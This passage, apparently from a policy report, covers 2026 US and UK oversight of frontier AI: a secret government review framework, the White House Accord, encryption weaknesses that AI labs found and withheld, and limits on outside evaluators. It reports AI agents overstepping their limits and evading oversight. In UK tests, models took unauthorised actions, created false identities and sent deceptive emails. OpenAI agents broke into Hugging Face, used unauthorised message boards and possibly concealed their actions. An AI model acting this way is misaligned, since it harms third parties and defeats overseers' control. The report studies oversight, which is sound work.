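These are good reasons to keep the tests and the threshold secret. They do not apply to the ordinary procedure that makes up much of a review framework, such as the length of the review, the officials who run it, and the way a company can challenge a decision. Publishing these details would not help an attacker much. The AEC had a stronger reason to keep its whole declassification guide secret, because the guide listed the facts that reviewers had to conceal.

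Secrecy also gives the invited companies an advantage. They can prepare a model for review, while others have to guess what the government wants or stay out. Open-source developers were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Others thought being exempt from review might help smaller developers catch up, because they would face fewer obligations.

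Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations opposed "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency oversee advanced AI.

In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that the government has a duty to explain how it reviews models, and that secrecy would entrench the largest companies.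 Earlier that month the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

The framework was still unpublished on 9 September. Reports from November and early December on the administration's AI policy do not mention a release, so it probably remained secret.

### The government's testing centre

The Commerce Department already had a unit for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute. It tested models before release and published reports on what they could do. In June 2026, according to unnamed sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, officials told CAISI to pause those reports while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says one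 of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda. But the centre did stop publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some officials reportedly thought the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for the review and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

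The pause limited what the public could learn about Fable 5. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may well have concluded this, but people outside the government had to rely on the company being tested to report the result.

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was also running the centre.

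Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, but the risk of interference is harder to dismiss while its reports stay secret, because outsiders could not tell if a conclusion had been changed.

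### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, CAISSI's British counterpart, has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It has also continued to publish uncomfortable results. In August it reported that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models had created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The report was also embarrassing for the institute, because its staff had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards.

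The institute's funding and openness do not give it a right to see a model. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the strongest models in future.

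The US government can also exclude foreign testers directly. The June order covered all foreign nationals, so until 30 June Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let British officials test Fable 5.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

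Sanger (2026) compares the new accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, says the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. The new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. The idea comes from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who visit nuclear sites but do not work for the organisations they inspect.

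David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement. He is probably right that an international agreement would take years, but the United States could also pass its own law, as it has for drug companies, which cannot approve their own products.

On 3 December administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement.

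| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

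The wording of the last item is weaker than the rest, so a company whose committee met late would not have broken its word.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce these dates under the accord. Each company hires its own auditor, and the committee is part of the company's own board. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The government can criticise a company publicly, and the June order showed that it is willing to use export controls, but the accord does not make export controls a penalty for missing a deadline. The milestones do not require a company to publish what its auditor or board committee finds.

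## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found and kept secret in 2026

On 2 December 2026, the day before officials and AI companies agreed on dates for the White House Accord, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption already in use. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Neither company said how the weaknesses work or which systems have them.

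That same week Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption, and many people assumed that the NSA's warning was about them. The companies say the secret findings are unrelated to those papers. The findings concern encryption that the government wants organisations to replace, whereas lattice cryptography is something organisations are starting to adopt.

### The old encryption and its replacement

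Much of the internet's security depends on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer form of public-key cryptography that uses shorter keys. No published method lets an ordinary computer break either in a reasonable time at the key lengths people use. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could break both, but nobody is known to have built one.

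To prepare for quantum computers, NIST has standardised post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks from quantum ones. Two of its main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. To break either standard, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds.

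Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard to solve. People trust a cipher because many good mathematicians have tried to break it and failed. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break this encryption. If a model is better at mathematics than earlier attackers were, their failures are less reassuring, even before the model finds a weakness.

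### From rumour to confirmation

According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026), Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers in November. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding such discoveries, and predicted that some would break encryption in use. The next day *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough.

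That weekend more than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess the lattice results. Its new website listed well-known names and promised a statement. Knodel notes the irony that the group was set up to give calm advice, but people took it as a sign of catastrophe.

The secret then leaked, according to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash does not reveal the text directly, but anyone can guess a title, compute its hash and check whether it matches. Hoskinson had not added random text to prevent this, and by 7:10 the next morning someone had recovered the title, which described the main result.

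Anthropic published the papers on the evening of 30 November, and the CIRG said they posed no short-term danger. For a day and a half, the rumours seemed to have been about a theoretical result.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hindustan Times reported that a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, but would not name the companies involved (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption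 Threat*).

On 3 December Google and the browser maker Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Elon Musk issued a warning that day, then said the next day that there was no immediate risk. On 4 December an OpenAI executive had to deny a hoax about a mathematical proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) published their joint statement on 5 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration issued its own statement to calm fears.

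### What the companies disclosed

| Question | What the companies said | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models | Which models, and whether both companies found the same weakness |
| When? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| What is weak? | The mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Which systems, and the methods of attack |
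| How serious is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost, and whether it would need a quantum computer |
| Does it affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No | The evidence for this |
| Whom did they tell? | The US government, "promptly" | Anyone else they told, and who can see the findings now |

The missing dates are the hardest omission to explain. An exact month would probably not help an attacker much, though it might help identify which model made the discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies told the government or how long the government waited before warning everyone else. Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public, and investors can't tell whether it already knew about the weakness at the time.

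Some people looked for clues in the NSA's official advice. It told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies, and suggested longer versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened the methods on its list, and had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway. Google and Mozilla may have been responding to the secret findings, to this advice, or to older worries about quantum computers.

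The agencies can't easily tell people what to replace without hinting at where the weakness is. They could reduce this problem by recommending that people replace all the older methods together, which quantum computers would eventually make necessary anyway.

### What cryptographers made of the lattice papers

The main lattice paper gives a method that a quantum computer could use against certain structured lattices. Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on these lattices, whose algebraic pattern keeps keys short but may also help an attacker. The method is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and it is much slower at real key sizes.

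As an invented example, suppose the old method takes 2^n steps to break a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 256, the new method needs 2^512 steps, far more than the old method's 2^256. At n = 4,096, it needs only 2^1,728 steps, compared with 2^4,096. The new method becomes faster at a key size of about 1,000, so it doesn't make smaller keys easier to break.

The CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also made several recommendations in case lattices turn out to be weaker than they look:

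- Organisations should use the highest security level that each application can support.
- They should combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.
- They should build systems in which they can quickly replace one scheme with another.
- NIST and other bodies should standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if some are less efficient.

Anthropic agreed that the result was a limited warning. It said the paper lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

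Anthropic published these results without releasing the Claude models that had found them. This matters less in mathematics than in most sciences, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found. By contrast, a biologist could not have repeated the bird-flu experiments from the redacted papers.

But a proof doesn't show what a model failed to find. Anthropic said it had tried to turn its method into a practical attack on widely used systems and could not. Most users care more about this negative result than about the theorem, and the result's value depends on how hard the model tried. The CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked, which attacks failed, and how much effort they spent on each system. Anthropic could report all of this without giving anyone access to the model.

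The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping the lattice paper secret for weeks had caused needless panic. thezvi replied that people had wrongly concluded from one harmless paper that nothing else was going on. Glazer's complaint is fair in hindsight, since the secrecy protected almost nothing. But Anthropic could not be sure the result was harmless until other cryptographers had tried to extend it, and the private review gave readers an outside opinion on the day the papers came out.

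### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December the NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). In the joint statement, the NSA and the other two agencies said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

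Both can be true, because the agencies denied only a threat that is immediate and widespread at once. The weaknesses could still be an immediate threat to a few important targets, or a threat to nearly everyone in several years. The companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat "to the public" is similarly limited, because a bank or a foreign ministry may be in more danger than an ordinary person.

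The agencies also wrote for different readers. The NSA addressed people who run military and intelligence networks, where some messages must stay secret for decades, while the joint statement was for everyone. But journalists and investors read both on the same afternoon, two days after the lattice papers came out. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to those papers, as did several other reports. One Slashdot reader found the timing strange and guessed that an AI company had found something much bigger, which the government had suppressed. The reader was right that there was something else, but nothing public shows that the government suppressed it against a company's wishes.

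Caputo and colleagues wrote that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Even cryptographers couldn't judge the danger. Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual", but neither he nor anyone else quoted could say what the AI companies had found. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this was weak reassurance because any evidence would have been secret.

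Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave clearer advice the same day. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended a "measured approach" for most users. The American agencies could have made the same distinction without revealing anything about the weaknesses. They could also have said plainly that the lattice papers were a separate matter, instead of leaving an unnamed official to tell a newspaper.

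### Mosca's inequality

An intelligence agency can copy an encrypted message today, store it, and read it once there is a way to break the encryption. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. In its 2023 guidance on quantum computers, the NSA warned that the effect could be particularly devastating for information that must stay secret for a long time.

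The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this danger, with quantum computers in mind. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The data are at risk if

X + Y > Z.

The organisation will keep using the old encryption for Y years. The last message it encrypts that way must stay secret for another X years, so the old encryption has to hold for X + Y years.

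The figures below are invented. The organisation in this example needs six years to change its encryption. It first expects the old encryption to last fifteen years, then learns of a mathematical discovery that cuts this to five.

| Data | X | Y | X + Y | If Z is 15 | If Z is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in codes | 0 | 6 | 6 | Safe | At risk |
| Commercial contracts | 7 | 6 | 13 | Safe | At risk |
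| Medical records | 25 | 6 | 31 | At risk | At risk |

The medical records were at risk even before the discovery, because a record sent today would have become readable in year 15, ten years too early. If the organisation responds by cutting its changeover to three years, the sign-in codes become safe again, because 0 + 3 is less than 5. The contracts and medical records remain at risk however quickly the organisation acts. A contract that someone copies today must stay secret for seven years but will become readable after five.

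In practice Y can be very long. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take twenty years or more to reach all national security systems (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). Owners will have to replace equipment that has encryption built into its hardware. Under British guidance, large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish the switch by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Reports differ on an American executive order from June 2026. Otto says it moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin say agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

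AI mainly makes Z harder to estimate. People can follow the progress of quantum computers, because building one takes years and much of the work is public. A mathematical discovery may come without warning, and whoever makes it can keep it secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and parts of the US government now know something about Z that other organisations need for their plans.

The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, although they had planned to take several more years. A hospital that intends to finish in 2035 has reason to take notice. But the companies' haste does not prove that current encryption will soon be broken, because they are attractive targets and can rebuild their systems faster than a hospital can.

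### The case for withholding the method

Many earlier arguments for secrecy were weak because defenders needed the secret information. Laboratories could not test antitoxins without the botulinum sequence, and health officials wanted the details of the flu experiments. In this case, replacement encryption already exists and, if the companies are right, does not have the same weakness. A bank needs to know that it should switch, but it can do so without knowing how the attack works.

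Publishing the method now would help attackers until organisations have replaced the affected encryption, which takes some of them many years. The short delay usual before publishing a software flaw would be reckless for a weakness in mathematics that many products share.

The companies also avoided the unilateralist's curse by coordinating what they said publicly. They consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and by 5 December they had agreed on a single text.

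But the secrecy has no obvious end date. Even after everyone has changed to the new encryption, publishing the method could expose messages that someone copied years earlier. In the example above, medical records sent just before the changeover would need protection for another 25 years. It would help to say now what would justify publication, such as a certain share of internet traffic using the new standards, and to review the decision each year.

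### The case against

The public has to take the companies' most important claims on trust. The whole plan depends on their claim that the post-quantum standards do not have the weaknesses. If the companies have missed a connection, organisations will spend years moving to encryption with a related problem. Independent cryptographers could look for a connection, as the CIRG did with the lattice papers, but the companies have not said whether any of them have seen the secret findings.

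The companies could show the work to a few outsiders under strict conditions. The lattice review produced a useful outside opinion within days, but the paper's title leaked before publication because someone who knew it carelessly posted a hash of it. A leak of the secret method would do far more damage, so the group of reviewers would have to be smaller and more careful.

Secrecy also depends on whether the companies can protect the findings. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that AI companies had recently shown that they can be hacked. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, praised how the companies and the government had handled the matter, but said the companies must now protect their models like "national security assets".

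The NSA's involvement is another reason for doubt, because a secret way to break common encryption would help the agency read foreign messages. As of 5 December, officials had apparently not said whether the equities process for software flaws covers these findings, or whether the government may use them. Foreign users of American standards also remember how the NSA treated academic cryptographers and its role in Dual_EC_DRBG. This time they do not have to rely on the agency alone, because the CIRG independently gave the same basic advice to adopt the new standards.

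Others may find the weaknesses soon. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a model of that strength can find them without extraordinary luck. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, which makes this evidence weaker. Every capable group can also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find in mathematics that people had studied for decades. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs", so they seem to expect secrecy only to delay rediscovery.

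### Goldwasser's argument about research

In their statement, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the theory of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries, particularly when people need time to assess a threat and protect themselves. It opposes slowing down research because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of AI companies. Slower research would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses first.

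Goldwasser has a business interest in the question. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. Such products generally rely on lattices, so her company benefits if customers stay confident in lattice-based encryption. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the history of DES supports part of it, since civilian designers kept making ciphers that were vulnerable to a method of attack that had been kept secret.

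The companies use her argument to justify testing their own models on cryptography. But it also implies that secrecy has limits, because adversaries who can make similar discoveries will not need the companies' methods for long. The argument is also in some tension with another of their promises, since both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those they sell, will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

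An academic who wants to test a cipher must do what those safeguards are meant to stop. If the safeguards work, the companies will keep the best tools for finding weaknesses, while independent cryptographers, whose scrutiny Goldwasser thinks essential, use weaker ones. Anthropic already gives vetted security teams and life scientists fuller access to its models. A similar programme for cryptographers would fit her argument better than refusing everyone, as long as someone other than the companies helped choose its members.

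### Who decided whom to warn

The companies say they worked closely with the government on what to disclose and when, but they don't say who had the final word. By 5 December, neither they nor the agencies had publicly explained who chose which other firms to tell, or what those firms learned. In the joint statement, officials said they were bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and operators of critical infrastructure. They also promised that infrastructure operators would have the information they need to upgrade (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). That information might be details of the weaknesses or only general advice.

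The eight companies that backed the government's warning may have known more than the public did, but their support does not prove it. Any firm that did know more could start replacing weak products before its competitors and plan its spending around a better estimate of Z. A smaller software company or a regional hospital had to work from the public statements.

It is also unclear what allied governments knew. Britain issued its advice on the same day as the NSA, which suggests the two coordinated, though British officials could have agreed on a date without seeing the findings. Neither the joint government statement nor the companies' statement mentions telling any foreign government. Yet banks and ministries everywhere use the same few kinds of public-key cryptography, and they will be harmed if the American assessment is too optimistic.

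The government has good reason not to publish a list of recipients, because thieves could use it to learn where to look. It could still publish the rule it used to choose them, name the allied governments it has informed, and give other countries a way to ask for a briefing.

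## Who controls what outside evaluators publish about AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic said that the encryption weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, but almost nobody outside the companies could check this. Outside evaluators, who examine a developer's models or safety practices without working for it, could test such claims and publish their findings. But they need the company's permission to access what they examine, and the company usually has some say over what they publish.

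At first, outside evaluators could publish almost nothing. In 2023 the team that later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tested GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and its work should not be called an audit. By June 2026 METR could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026).

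### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators need access to a company's models, records of what those models did, conversations with staff, computing power and time. The company controls all of these, so it can influence a report without editing it.

An AI company can let outside evaluators study its public models but not its unreleased ones. Even with a public model, evaluators often need a version without the usual safeguards, which block many of the tests. The company also decides which records to hand over, and rare behaviour is easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose a model tries to hide its actions in one of every 500 transcripts. An evaluator who reads 285 transcripts chosen at random has a 57% chance of seeing no cases. With 1,300 transcripts, the chance falls to 7%. Outsiders cannot calculate these odds if the company chooses the transcripts, because the sample is no longer random.

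Employees know which records evaluators should ask for. They "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company that chooses whom evaluators may interview can steer them away from the employees who could tell them the most. The company also sets the dates of the visit, and a short visit leaves questions unanswered, which evaluators can only list as limitations in their report.

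Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for computing power. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs them to let it run enough tests.

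Auditors can sometimes make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access each network had to a model's inner workings, how many queries it could send and how large it was. When the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the inner workings. That access was decisive in another task, which was to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different query.

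An outsider with only a customer's access can therefore do useful work on bias, but would struggle to catch a company that cheats. These two tests used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the study left out documents and interviews, so the results are a rough guide at best to what evaluators need at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

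The agreement of 29 July covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in a general plan the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair because the test had accidentally set some agents impossible tasks, but a flawed test would also be a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than a badly behaved model.

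Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators raised questions about the data in their first report and noted gaps in their second, and OpenAI invited them back each time. The three visits totaled six days, and the last was on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used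 the main message board.

The investigators used the late records to correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the others' work. A report based only on the two planned days would probably have included the mistake.

OpenAI was also generous in some ways. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model use and raised their rate limit tenfold over the three visits. The investigators could not question the main model involved, but OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to it too.

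OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The agreement protected their right to describe its main terms. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text notes it.

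Readers can see marked redactions in a report, but not what its authors toned down themselves. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worked with the risk in mind that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said this "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, but that they still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

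Nothing suggests that they hid a finding, and few organisations would have admitted to the pressure. METR has also published unfavourable findings and kept its access. In May 2026 it judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. But METR can investigate the next incident only if a company invites it, and readers can't tell which sentences METR softened for that reason.

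### Promises of independence

On 12 September, just over two weeks after the report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". That month, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

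In an October report, however, two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. One said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

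Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

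Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve the work of newcomers, and OpenAI did not make clear what counts as confidential.

The fear of leaks has some basis. Earlier in 2026, an attacker stole a key from one of METR's systems and used a developer's public models for three weeks, consuming roughly $600,000 in credits. METR did not notice at first, partly because its own tests use so much computing power. It believes the attacker saw no sensitive information.

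But information that a company considers a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a rival would be interested in how a developer rewards its model during training, but those rewards may also explain why the model cheats. Having an employee watch the evaluators might prevent some leaks, but the company would also learn which of its staff had spoken to the evaluators and what those staff had said.

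### The first embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models in training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The exact details were "still being worked out". Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with a leading developer than a non-profit does.

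METR got firmer terms from Anthropic on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

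NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and far more access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic may sensibly want to see how a new partner handles secrets first, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the company it is reviewing.

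On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining them, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's. Most of the details come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

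| Evaluator | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | In October, more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Approved staff only; redaction of confidential information |
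| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

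Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep a true statement out of the report when the only proof is inside the company.

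In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, so such an employee can't raise a complaint with Apollo in private. Von Arx said none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

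OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. They called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi reports that the company had accused them of improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Employees who know about the accusation may say less to the next evaluator, whether or not it was fair.

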